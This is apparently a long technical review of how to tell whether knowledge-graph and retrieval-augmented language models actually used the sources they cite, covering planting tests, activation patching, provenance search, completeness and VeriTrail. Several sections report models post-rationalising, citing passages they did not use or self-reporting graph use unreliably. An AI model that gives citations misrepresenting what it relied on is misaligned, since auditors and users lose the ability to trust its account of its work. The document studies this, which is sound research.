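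The two studies measured different things in different systems, so this does not contradict the rate of 30.3. Think-on-Graph's model searches the graph one step at a time and may never reach the relevant facts. In Yao and colleagues' system, a trained graph neural network selects paths before the model receives the question's facts. The version they scored supplied an average of about 32 statements per question on WebQSP and 39 on ComplexWebQuestions. A model with the right statements already in its prompt has less need to rely on memory.

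The samples also differ, because Liu and colleagues count every question, while Yao and colleagues leave out those for which the system gave no correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini, that excluded about 31% of ComplexWebQuestions. If the score on the remaining 69% was exactly 0.9, about 62% of all questions had both a correct answer and a favourable judgment. The omitted questions are probably the ones where retrieval failed most often.

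Analyzing only correct answers also affects the results for a single agent. Sun and colleagues examined Think-on-Graph's correct answers on three benchmarks. Roughly 20% came from memory alone and 7% combined memory with the graph, which leaves about 73% from the graph alone. Under Liu and colleagues' weights, these shares give a rate of about 77, far above the 56.5 and 30.3 that Liu and colleagues measured for the same agent. The two studies used different models and partly different benchmarks, but part of the gap probably arises because Sun and colleagues excluded wrong answers, which often come from memory after a failed search.

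Even when an answer is correct, it can be hard to tell what the search contributed. Sun and colleagues compared the agent's paths with the relations in each benchmark's query and found no overlap for about 21% of the correct answers. They conclude that the agent had found new routes through the graph. Some of these may be new routes, but about as many correct answers came from memory alone, so in other cases the search could have failed and the model remembered the answer.

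The biggest difference is that CCoR's software logs which fallback it used, whereas Yao and colleagues rely on a model to assign the label. Their published prompt instructs the model to answer the question and then state whether it used the retrieved paths, which is closer to a self-report than to an independent judgment. If a remembered answer also appears in those paths, a "yes" would look plausible whether or not it was true.

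*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses another measure, which treats each step of the model's written reasoning as a triple and counts the reasoning as faithful if the steps form a path in the graph from the question to the answer. Plain chain-of-thought prompting can pass this test because the graph may support steps that the model remembered, even though the prompting method's Knowledge-Grounded Rate is 0 by definition. The test is useful for checking whether the graph supports the reasoning, but a developer who reports a "faithfulness" score should specify which measure it is.

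Relying more on the graph can make answers worse. *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* argues that retrieving facts before answering makes models depend too heavily on those facts, which amplifies errors about entities. If the retriever confuses two people with the same name, a model that follows the retrieved facts will give the wrong answer but score higher for grounding than a model that ignores them and remembers the right person.

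### What a weight of 1 can hide

The Knowledge-Grounded Rate classifies answers by how a system produced them. An auditor can learn a good deal from this when a database returns the answer to a query, because the answer cannot come from a model's memory. But Liu and colleagues must also have given full weight to some answers that a model wrote. Think-on-Graph's model writes every answer after reading paths from the graph, and the system scored 56.5 on WebQSP. A system whose answers were all mixed or from memory could score at most 50, so at least 13% of Think-on-Graph's answers must have received a weight of 1.

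For those answers, the label applies only if the model added nothing from its own knowledge, and the route cannot establish that. Even when the prompt states Spielberg's nationality, the model may have answered from memory. Finding out would require a test, such as changing the statement and checking whether the answer changes.

Even when a database produces the answer, the model has chosen which relations to follow. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the question is which film starring Tupac Shakur has a character named Mr. Woodson. One path goes from Shakur through his film roles to *Gridlock'd*, and another goes through his music recordings to a release with the same name. An agent that followed the second path could return the right title and get full weight, even though a recording is not evidence that he acted in the film.

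The model can also miss a condition. If it finds no remaining conditions, CCoR runs the main chain alone. For the directors question, that query would omit nationality and return Hooper. The answer would still get a weight of 1 because the search would have finished without a fallback.

Finally, a fact from the graph can be out of date. The benchmark still counts Varela as the correct answer to the question about who controls Panama, although he left office in 2019. A model with more recent training data might name the current president from memory and lose marks for both accuracy and grounding.

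For an auditor, CCoR's log is more useful than the system-wide rate of 69.1, which does not show whether a particular answer needs checking. The log records which fallback CCoR used for each answer and what triggered it. If a customer disputes an answer, the auditor can look up whether the model filtered the candidates from memory, then check the condition that the second chain failed to resolve.

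## Sources that support a claim and sources the model used

CCoR's log doesn't show whether a model took a fact from a statement in its prompt, or recalled the fact and cited the statement afterwards. To tell the two apart, researchers alter the model's input or internal computations and see whether the answer or citation changes.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the model had retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can therefore be unfaithful because the document doesn't support the statement or because the model didn't use the document.

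Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", which the model answers with Berlin and a citation. Here is a version of it with all four combinations:

| | The model used the document | The model did not use the document |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the claim** | It states that Berlin is the capital, and the model takes the answer from it | It states that Berlin is the capital, but the model answers from memory and then cites it |
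| **The document does not support the claim** | It states that Germany's parliament sits in Berlin, and the model concludes that Berlin is the capital | It praises Berlin's nightlife, and the model cites it because the name matches |

Inferring a country's capital from where its parliament sits gives the right answer here, but it is unreliable. The Dutch parliament, for example, sits in The Hague, although the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam.

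Some systems write the answer first and then search for a document to cite. If the model never received that document, it cannot have used it to write the answer. Other systems have the model write citations along with the answer. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations more likely to be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction, although its "contributive" sources are training data rather than documents in the prompt. It points out that corroboration does not depend on the model. If a different model had written the same sentence, the same sources would support it. A reader can therefore check support with only the sentence and the source, but needs access to the model to test whether it used the source.

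### When support is enough

A fact-checker can reasonably ignore whether the model used the source it cites. A historian who remembers the date of a treaty will look up a source for it before publishing, and nobody considers the footnote dishonest. That source may even be better than the one the historian learned the date from.

Checking whether sources support a system's claims can also help predict how the system will behave. A developer could have people check 1,000 citations and use the results to estimate the error rate on similar questions, without knowing which sources the model used.

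That estimate can fail when the sources change. Suppose one system reads the name of Panama's president from the graph and another recalls it from training. While the two agree, both pass every check for support, so no sample of their citations would reveal the difference. After an election, editors update the graph, and only the first system starts giving the new name. A developer correcting a wrong name also needs to know which kind of system produced it, because updating the graph won't fix the second kind.

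Whether the model used a source also matters when a decision could have an improper cause. A bank's model might refuse a mortgage because of the applicant's neighbourhood but cite a low income. The low income would also have justified the refusal, but a regulator investigating discrimination needs to know what caused it. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be too complex to check quickly for support. Readers may then trust a citation because they assume that the model worked from the source.

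### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. The model answered questions using five documents. They then copied a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. A bare phrase doesn't establish anything about penguins, so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

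The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The researchers did not measure how often the model cited these documents without the added phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters:

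1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. A program takes four consecutive words from a cited sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

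The citation moved in this way for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, three question sets based on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses web text, it moved for only 2.9%. The prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the questions and passages, but the study's results don't show which feature matters.

Khan and Bhuyan use the same prompt without the planted words as a control, and subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage anyway. In their main test this rate must be zero, because they chose a passage the model had not cited, and the model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt gives the same answer. When they replaced a passage with one from another question, they had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

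The control makes a large difference when the altered passage is one the answer already cites for another sentence. On Natural Questions, 58 of 69 new answers (84%) cited the altered passage somewhere. Without the planted words, all 69 cited it, because the researchers had selected it for being cited. The 84% therefore doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations on the matching sentence, the rate was 13%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is for the same kind of document and has no such control, so it may be too high.

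### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan describe about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia-based questions as unfaithful. Their test does not measure how often ordinary citations point to sources the model didn't use. In the Ledger case, the model may well have used the passage about Ledger in its first answer. When a citation stayed where it was, the model may still have answered from memory. The true rate of post-rationalisation could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

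The test directly measures something closer to whether a source supports a claim than whether the model used it. The altered plot summary doesn't establish that Ledger played the Joker in the film, but the model cited it anyway. If a few copied words can lead the model to cite one passage over another that answers the question, an auditor shouldn't treat the citation as evidence of what the model used.

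Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation, that the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this applies. They also always added the words at the end, so their position may have had an effect.

They then looked at whether training for correct answers improves citations. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward when a program finds that its final answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved:

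| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was reliably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study had a good chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed smaller improvements. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search for their own. They might cite differently when they can search.

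The result is unsurprising because an agent earns the same reward whichever passage it cites. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty when a citation follows planted words. But a model could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring the last few words of each passage, so developers would need a different test to check whether its citations had improved.

All four of these models have 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. They found 113 pairs of web pages in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. The model cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer than the prose version, but the effect on whether it cited the page at all was unclear. In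 one pair about passport rules, the rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four as structured text.

The experiment measured which pages the model cited, not which ones it used. It does show that the number of citations a page receives depends partly on its presentation, even in a stronger model. When Selvam and Ghosh generated some answers twice from identical input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page changed. A researcher who removes a source and sees a citation change should therefore repeat the run several times before concluding that the removal caused it.

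### Inside the citation decision

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what a citation depends on. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question about Uganda's capital, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They measured how strongly the model preferred to continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, rather than a full stop.

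They then used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each word at each of its layers. Patching copies some of them from one run into the other and measures how much the preference changes:

```
score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)
```

Suppose the preference for a citation is 4 when the model is given the relevant document and −2 when it is given the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations from the first run into the second raises the preference to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference.

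One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question, where changing the activations was enough to restore or break the citation. The question is the same in both runs, but its activations differ because only the relevant document also mentions Uganda. The activations at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences, which is surprising if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues, such as an entity name that appears in both the question and the document.

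Whether the model cites a source depends on several components. Disrupting one particular part of layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any one such part typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Amplifying a group of components by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. They can't be entirely separate, because amplifying the same components on harder questions with several documents also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

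Patching gives causal evidence that changing a component changes the citation, but it doesn't show how information travels between components. Van Dort and Heuss didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they can't tell whether the model took "Kampala" from the document or from memory. A component that raises the score might be delaying the full stop rather than promoting a citation.

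The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen factual sentences with a similar structure, so a match on the name "Uganda" was probably a good guide to relevance in this experiment. A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would be a harder test, because it contains the name but not the answer. The detailed results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and very short documents, and other models may behave differently.

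### Finding the sentences that reproduce an answer

Lin and colleagues, who found that models often name sentences that don't reproduce their own answers, built a tool called BLIP that doesn't rely on the model's citations or its internals. It looks for a small part of the input from which the same model gives an equivalent answer. They call such a part verifiable provenance, and it is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. BLIP finds it in three steps:

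1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two and so on, until the answer matches the original. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a faster search that halves the range each time.
3. It removes sentences from what remains, starting at the end, and keeps each removal that leaves the answer unchanged. It stops when no single sentence can go.

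A language model judges whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on seven datasets, five of them with ordinary text. These are the results for their recommended version with GPT-4o-mini:

| Dataset | Material | Share of the text returned | Cost compared with answering the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | Scientific papers | 3.3% | 1.3 times |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 4.6% | 1.1 times |
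| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 7.9% | 1.1 times |
| CUAD | Legal contracts | 2.8% | 1.4 times |
| PubMedQA | Medical research | 11.3% | 1.2 times |

The returned text always reproduced the answer because BLIP only keeps text that does. The other two datasets are a better test because the researchers knew the correct source rows in their tables about films and restaurants. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, depending on the table and the difficulty. In a small study, eight people rated its results 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages found by ordinary retrieval.

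Text that reproduces an answer still may not support it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a model is asked when a paper was published. A reference to another paper from the same year can lead it to the right answer, but isn't evidence for the claim. In another, the model calculates the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The number 3 alone reproduces the answer, so BLIP could return it and leave out the other four numbers. Lin and colleagues warn that their method is less useful for averages and questions involving negation. They call text that would lead a person to the same answer "true provenance", and only a person can confirm that BLIP has found it.

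### When the model already knows the answer

Lin and colleagues don't discuss what happens when the model can answer without any text, but we can work it out from their definitions. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Steven Spielberg is an American director", and the question is about his nationality. If the model can already answer without the article, it gives the same answer from the top-ranked block, whatever that block contains. BLIP then removes every sentence, because the answer never changes, and the minimal provenance is an empty text.

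This is a useful warning that the model didn't need the article. But a fact-checker would have no passage to read, even though the article supports the claim. If a developer modified BLIP to return at least one sentence, BLIP would keep the first sentence of the top-ranked block, because it removes sentences from the end, and that first sentence might have nothing to do with Spielberg's nationality.

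A developer could instead tell the model to answer only from the text and otherwise reply that it doesn't know. BLIP would then return whatever text was enough to make the model answer. This could be the sentence about Spielberg's nationality, or any sentence containing his name if a matching name leads the model to give its memorized answer.

An empty result doesn't prove that the model, given the whole article, answered from memory. It may have read the nationality there even though it could have answered without the article. The directors query had the same problem. The database reached Spielberg through both Tom Hanks and Daniel Day-Lewis, so deleting either route left the answer unchanged.

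Changing the source can reveal more than removing it. If a researcher replaces "American" with "Canadian" in the article and the model answers "Canadian", that is good evidence that the model relies on that sentence. If the answer stays "American", the sentence may have had no effect, or the model's memory may have outweighed it. Wallat and colleagues' account of faithfulness allows a model to use other evidence or memory when the cited information changes. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not use the source.

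### Tests on knowledge graphs

Most of this evidence comes from text passages. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) report the most direct test on a knowledge graph. They ran an agent based on Mistral-Small-4, a 119-billion-parameter model, on a graph of 1,815 entities. They excluded five of their 30 questions because the model could answer them without the graph. For each of the other 25, they removed parts of the graph and had the agent search again.

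| Change to the graph | Correct answers out of 25 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | – |
| Remove the cited entities | 9 | 76% |
| Remove the same number of uncited entities at random | 21 | 31% |
| Remove entities the agent visited but did not cite | 17 | 32% |
| Keep only the cited entities | 17 | 40% |

The random removals are a control, like Khan and Bhuyan's runs without planted words. They changed 31% of the answers, while removing the cited entities changed 76%. The cited entities therefore mattered to the agent's answers, which is more encouraging than the results from text passages.

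Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the entities the agent visited but didn't cite also influenced its answers. It typically visited about 12 entities and cited two. The evidence for this agent is weak, because removing the uncited entities changed about as many answers as removing random ones. The evidence is stronger for two versions with stricter citation rules. One could cite only entities it had visited, and the other had to submit its evidence before answering. When only the cited entities were left in the graph, the first version's correct answers fell from 18 to 6 and the second's from 20 to 7.

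Those agents may have needed the missing entities to reach their answers. If an agent answering the directors question cites only Tom Hooper, a graph reduced to the entities it cited has no path from the award to him. An auditor who wants to know how the agent found Hooper needs the record of its search as well as its citations.

With 25 questions, a difference of one or two correct answers means little. Although the experiment excludes questions the model could answer alone, the model may still remember one of the two facts that a question requires. The experiment also removes whole entities, so the result can't show which graph statement the agent used. Removing Spielberg, for example, deletes his nationality along with all his collaborations.

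*XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) removes one entity or relation at a time from the retrieved part of the graph. The model then answers again without a new search, and the more the answer changes, the higher the removed item scores. *XGRAG* then divides all the scores by the largest, which hides cases where no item mattered. If the model can give Spielberg's nationality without the graph, removing either of two statements might only slightly change the answer's wording, giving scores of 0.02 and 0.01. After the division these become 1 and 0.5, which makes the first statement look decisive.

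Li and colleagues evaluate these scores against a list of relevant items, which they build by comparing each item's wording with the answer. The statement (Steven Spielberg, nationality, American) would probably count as relevant to the answer "Spielberg is American" even if the model had recalled it. A good result is evidence that the method finds statements that resemble the answer, which may not be the ones the model used. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) also alters parts of a graph, but it uses the graph's paths to guide the search for documents. Removing a relation could therefore change the answer because the model receives different documents.

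Benchmarks for citing graph statements also don't test whether the model used the statements it cites. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) counts a citation as correct if it exactly matches a triple in the graph retrieved for the question, and also scores whether the citations cover the triples needed for the answer. A model that recalled Spielberg's nationality from training and then cited the matching triple would get full marks.

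None of these graph studies includes a planting test. The test would need adapting, because adding four words to a triple changes the fact it states. A researcher could instead ask for Tom Hooper's nationality, add (Tom Hooper, award, Academy Award) to the prompt and check whether the citation moves to that triple. If models choose citations by matching names, this could be a serious problem, since every statement about Hooper contains his name. A program could catch this mistake by comparing the relation in the cited statement with the one in the claim.

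That program can't test whether the model used a statement, but a developer can, by changing "British" to "Canadian" in the nationality statement and running the question several times with each version. This is easier in a graph than in a document collection, where the nationality may appear in many sentences. But GraphRAG systems often give the model source text along with the statements, and the developer has to change the nationality there too, or the original answer will still be in the model's input.

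## Claims the model infers that no source states

A developer can test whether a model used Hooper's nationality by changing the single graph statement that contains it. Many claims in model answers have no such statement. A claim is inferred if no single source states it and the model reached it by combining or extending sources. To check an inferred claim, an auditor needs the premises and the rule that leads from them to the conclusion. A list of citations contains at most the premises, and often not all of them.

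### Six kinds of inference

The table gives an example of each kind. The numbers of Firth's American collaborators are invented.

| Kind | Inferred claim | What the graph states | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining facts | Tom Hooper has worked with a Best Actor winner | Colin Firth won Best Actor; Firth has worked with Hooper | Both statements are about the same Colin Firth |
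| Comparing | Tom Hanks first won Best Actor 17 years before Firth | A year for each award | Both years follow the same convention |
| Counting | Only three American directors have worked with Firth | Three collaborations and three nationalities | There are no others |
| Concluding from absence | Hooper has never worked with Hanks | Nothing about the two men together | The graph would include the collaboration if there had been one |
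| Generalising | Best Actor winners usually work with Steven Spielberg | Hanks and Daniel Day-Lewis have both worked with him | These two are typical of the winners |
| Assigning a cause | The award led more American directors to work with Firth | He worked with two before the award and five after it | The increase would not have happened without the award |

When a model infers a claim by joining two statements, a list of their sources is nearly enough to audit it. If Firth won an award and has worked with a director, that director has worked with a winner of the award. The same inference holds for any names. Firth's identifier appears in both statements and connects them correctly unless the system has merged two people by mistake.

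Comparing two dates takes only arithmetic, but the dates have to refer to the same kind of event. Tom Hanks first won the Best Actor Oscar in 1994 for a 1993 film, and Colin Firth won it in 2011 for a 2010 film. If the graph has the year of the film for Hanks and the year of the ceremony for Firth, the model will calculate a gap of 18 years instead of 17, even though both dates are correct and well sourced. An auditor can find the mistake only if the sources show whether each date is for the film or the ceremony.

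No rule guarantees that a generalisation is true. Its strength depends on how many cases the model examined and how it chose them. Hanks and Day-Lewis are two of the 97 winners in Liu and colleagues' graph, and an agent that keeps the three most promising options at each step doesn't select winners at random. The auditor also needs to know about the winners the agent skipped, but the citations won't include them.

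The claim about the award's effect is weaker still, because Firth's career might have been growing anyway. An auditor would want a comparison, perhaps with actors who were nominated in the same years and lost. The graph may well contain that data, but the dates of Firth's collaborations can't substitute for it. If a film historian had written that the award caused the increase, the claim would have a source, and the auditor could ask what evidence the historian had.

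One sentence can involve several kinds of inference. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give an example in *VeriTrail*, "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare." One text mentions an acquisition in 2020, another mentions a different one, and a third describes the company's acquisition strategy that year as focused on healthcare. They consider the claim supported by the three together. Most readers would probably agree, but they would also be assuming that there was no third acquisition and that these two were part of the strategy.

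### Why counts and absences need a complete graph

"Only three American directors have worked with Firth" means that at least three have and that no more than three have. The first claim follows from the graph's statements about collaborations and nationalities, provided the three identifiers belong to different people. The second doesn't follow from any number of such statements, because the graph may be missing a fourth director.

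Users of large knowledge graphs normally assume that the graphs are incomplete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains the two traditional ways of interpreting a missing statement. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, which is reasonable for a company's list of its own employees, while the open-world assumption allows that it may be true or false. The open-world assumption is safer for a graph built from the web, but under it no question can be answered "no". For example, a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens would have to return nothing, because the graph could be missing a record of US citizenship for any of them.

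A compromise is the partial completeness assumption, which holds that if the graph has at least one value for a person and a relation, it has all of them. This works well for places of birth, since everyone has only one. It fails for Marie Curie's citizenship in Razniewski and colleagues' sample graph, which lists only Poland, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. A model that relied on the assumption would infer that she was never a French citizen.

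The missing premise can be stated precisely. Let K be the graph, Kⁱ an ideal graph containing every true statement, and σ a pattern such as (Colin Firth, workedWith, anyone). The graph is complete for that pattern if selecting the matching statements gives the same result in both:

```
σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)
```

"Only three" requires complete records of Firth's collaborations and of the nationality of every director among them. A director without a recorded nationality would be left out of the count. The claim also needs a date, since Firth's next film could change the answer.

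Someone has to supply the premise that a list is complete, and some sources do. IMDb, for example, marks the cast lists of some films as complete. A document may also give a total to compare with the graph. In Razniewski and colleagues' example, a graph that lists two of Curie's 37 awards has about 5% of them. A developer can store a statement about completeness with its own identifier and source, like any other statement. An answer can then cite it along with the sources for the three directors, which don't show on their own that the list is complete.

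Where nobody has made such a statement, it is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing. One method treats edits to a collaborative graph as a sample of the real world:

```
estimated total = D / (1 − f/n)
```

Here D is the number of items the graph already has, n is the number of items in the sample, and f is the number that appear in the sample only once. Suppose a graph has 300 American directors, and editors touched 100 of them last month, 20 only once. The estimated total is 300 / (1 − 0.2) = 375, so about 75 are missing. In tests on Wikidata, estimators of this type converged on the true number for five of eight classes. An auditor can use an estimate to see that a count is unsafe, but not to identify the missing directors.

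### A false answer from true statements

Suppose a user asks whether an American directed the performance for which Firth won Best Actor. The correct answer is no, because he won for *The King's Speech*, which Hooper directed. The graph also contains three true statements: Firth won Best Actor (`ex:f`), he has worked with Tom Ford (`ex:w`), and Ford is American (`ex:n`). The table shows an unsound answer to the user's question and a sound answer to a different one, both citing these statements.

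| Step | Cites | Unsound answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ex:f` | Firth has won Best Actor | Firth has won Best Actor |
| 2 | `ex:w` | Firth has worked with Ford, so Ford has worked with a Best Actor winner | Firth has worked with Ford, so Ford has worked with a Best Actor winner |
| 3 | – | Ford therefore directed Firth's winning performance | At least one Best Actor winner has therefore worked with Ford |
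| 4 | `ex:n` | Ford is American, so an American directed Firth's winning performance | Ford is American, so at least one Best Actor winner has worked with an American |

The error is in step 3 of the unsound answer. Ford did direct Firth, but in *A Single Man*, for which Firth was nominated but didn't win. Step 4 follows validly from step 3, so a reviewer who checked only step 4 would find nothing wrong.

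A detailed PROV record of the unsound answer would treat each step as an entity and link it to what it was made from:

```
wasDerivedFrom(ex:step1, ex:f)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:step2, ex:step1)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:step2, ex:w)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:step3, ex:step2)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:step4, ex:step3)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:step4, ex:n)
```

The record of the sound answer has the same six lines. Only the text of steps 3 and 4 differs, and PROV's validity test does not check that text. The links are accurate in both records, because the model built each step from the one before.

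This case is harder to detect than a claim that contradicts its sources, because all three cited statements are true and none conflicts with the conclusion. To refute the conclusion, the reviewer needs a statement the answer doesn't cite, about who directed *The King's Speech*. Writing down the rule behind step 3 would also expose the error, because the rule would have to be something like "anyone who has worked with a winner directed the winning performance."

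*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording derivation and support as separate relations. It uses the term "attributable hallucination" for a claim derived from a source that does not support it. In this scheme, step 3 would have a derivation link to step 2 but no support link. Someone would still have to judge whether to add the support link, and could make the same mistake as the model.

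More steps mean more chances of an error. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each step right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all four steps are right is then 0.95⁴, or 81%. It falls to 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. If each of the three cited statements also has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, the extraction error rate in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, the four-step answer has a 76% chance of containing no error. Checking every source would raise that only to 81%.

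Reasoning errors probably aren't independent, because a misunderstanding at one step can cause another at the next. With a 5% error rate per step, the chance that all four steps are right ranges from 80%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if they always do. Assuming independence gives about 81%, which is close to the worst case. For twenty steps the range is 0% to 95%, so the independence assumption matters much more. An answer with a faulty step can also be true by luck.

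### Summaries of summaries

The Ford answer cites three statements, which anyone can read in a minute. Microsoft's GraphRAG can produce a claim from hundreds. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed it for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are, which no single passage answers. It works as follows:

1. As the model extracts the graph, it also writes a short description of each entity and relationship. It then combines the descriptions of items that occur in several chunks.
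2. An algorithm divides each cluster of closely connected entities, called a community, into smaller ones.
3. The model writes a report on each community. If a large community's descriptions don't fit in the prompt, the system replaces some of them with reports on the smaller communities inside it.
4. For each question, the model writes partial answers from groups of reports and rates how helpful each one is. It then combines the most helpful into a final answer.

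Edge and colleagues applied this to podcast transcripts of about a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The graph had 8,564 entities and 20,691 relationships, and 34 reports covered its largest communities. Each report covered an average of about 250 entities and up to 600 relationships. For a collection of news articles, the averages were about 290 entities and 350 relationships.

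Suppose the final answer claims that podcast guests generally favour more regulation. A record that links this claim to 600 relationships may be correct, but nobody will read them all, and the record doesn't show which ones matter. Since the claim is a generalisation, the auditor also needs to know which guests the report omitted. The system adds descriptions to the prompt in order of prominence, starting with relationships between the best-connected entities, until the prompt is full. Guests whom the transcripts rarely mention are therefore more likely to be left out, along with their opinions.

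### Tracing claims through intermediate texts

Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft, built VeriTrail to check claims produced in this way. It requires a record of every intermediate text and of the inputs that went into each. Starting from the final answer, it works backwards:

1. A model splits the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, a model reads the texts from which the answer was written and selects sentences that strongly imply that all or part of the claim is true or false.
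3. The model decides whether the selected evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it, or is inconclusive.
4. VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts where it found evidence and repeats the check. If the claim wasn't fully supported, it moves back to the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
5. It stops when it reaches the source documents or after a set number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts.

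For a supported claim, VeriTrail produces a trail of sentences from the answer back to the sources. For an unsupported claim, it looks for the last stage at which the texts still supported it. If a community report supports the claim but the material behind that report doesn't, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the report.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two datasets. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, which a model summarised in stages. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. People judged 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims not fully supported. Results in the table are for GPT-4o unless another model is named. Macro F1 averages the scores for supported and unsupported claims.

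| Method | Books: macro F1 | News: macro F1 | News: unsupported claims it caught | News: flagged claims that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 74.0 | 76.6 | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 84.5 | 79.5 | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieving the 15 most similar source passages | 69.6 | 75.1 | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the sources | 61.1 | 49.8 | 70.1% | 29.4% |

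The version with the best overall score missed 44% of the unsupported news claims. An auditor more worried about missed errors should choose the version that stops after one negative verdict, although nearly half the claims it flags will be false alarms. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

Community reports were the main source of errors in GraphRAG. VeriTrail traced 41% of the unsupported claims it correctly caught to that stage, 22% to the final answer, and 15% to the original extraction. These are VeriTrail's own attributions, averaged over several versions, but they suggest that errors often enter when a model condenses many statements into one text.

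VeriTrail's model can also make invalid inferences. One book summary described a woman as eager to reunite with her husband Harry. The evidence showed only that she was excited about seeing him, but the model treated this as evidence that they were married. In another case, it accepted the claim that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine because member states had done so. The people who labelled the news claims often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so reasonable readers can differ over whether a text strongly implies a claim.

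VeriTrail does not solve the completeness problem. Metropolitansky and Larson instruct the model to assume that the excerpts contain all the information it needs. If an interview mentions one team that John led, the model must reject the claim that he led three. This is a sensible way to check a summary, but it is a closed-world assumption. If the excerpts listed three American directors who had worked with Firth, VeriTrail would presumably accept "only three".

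### Auditing research agents claim by claim

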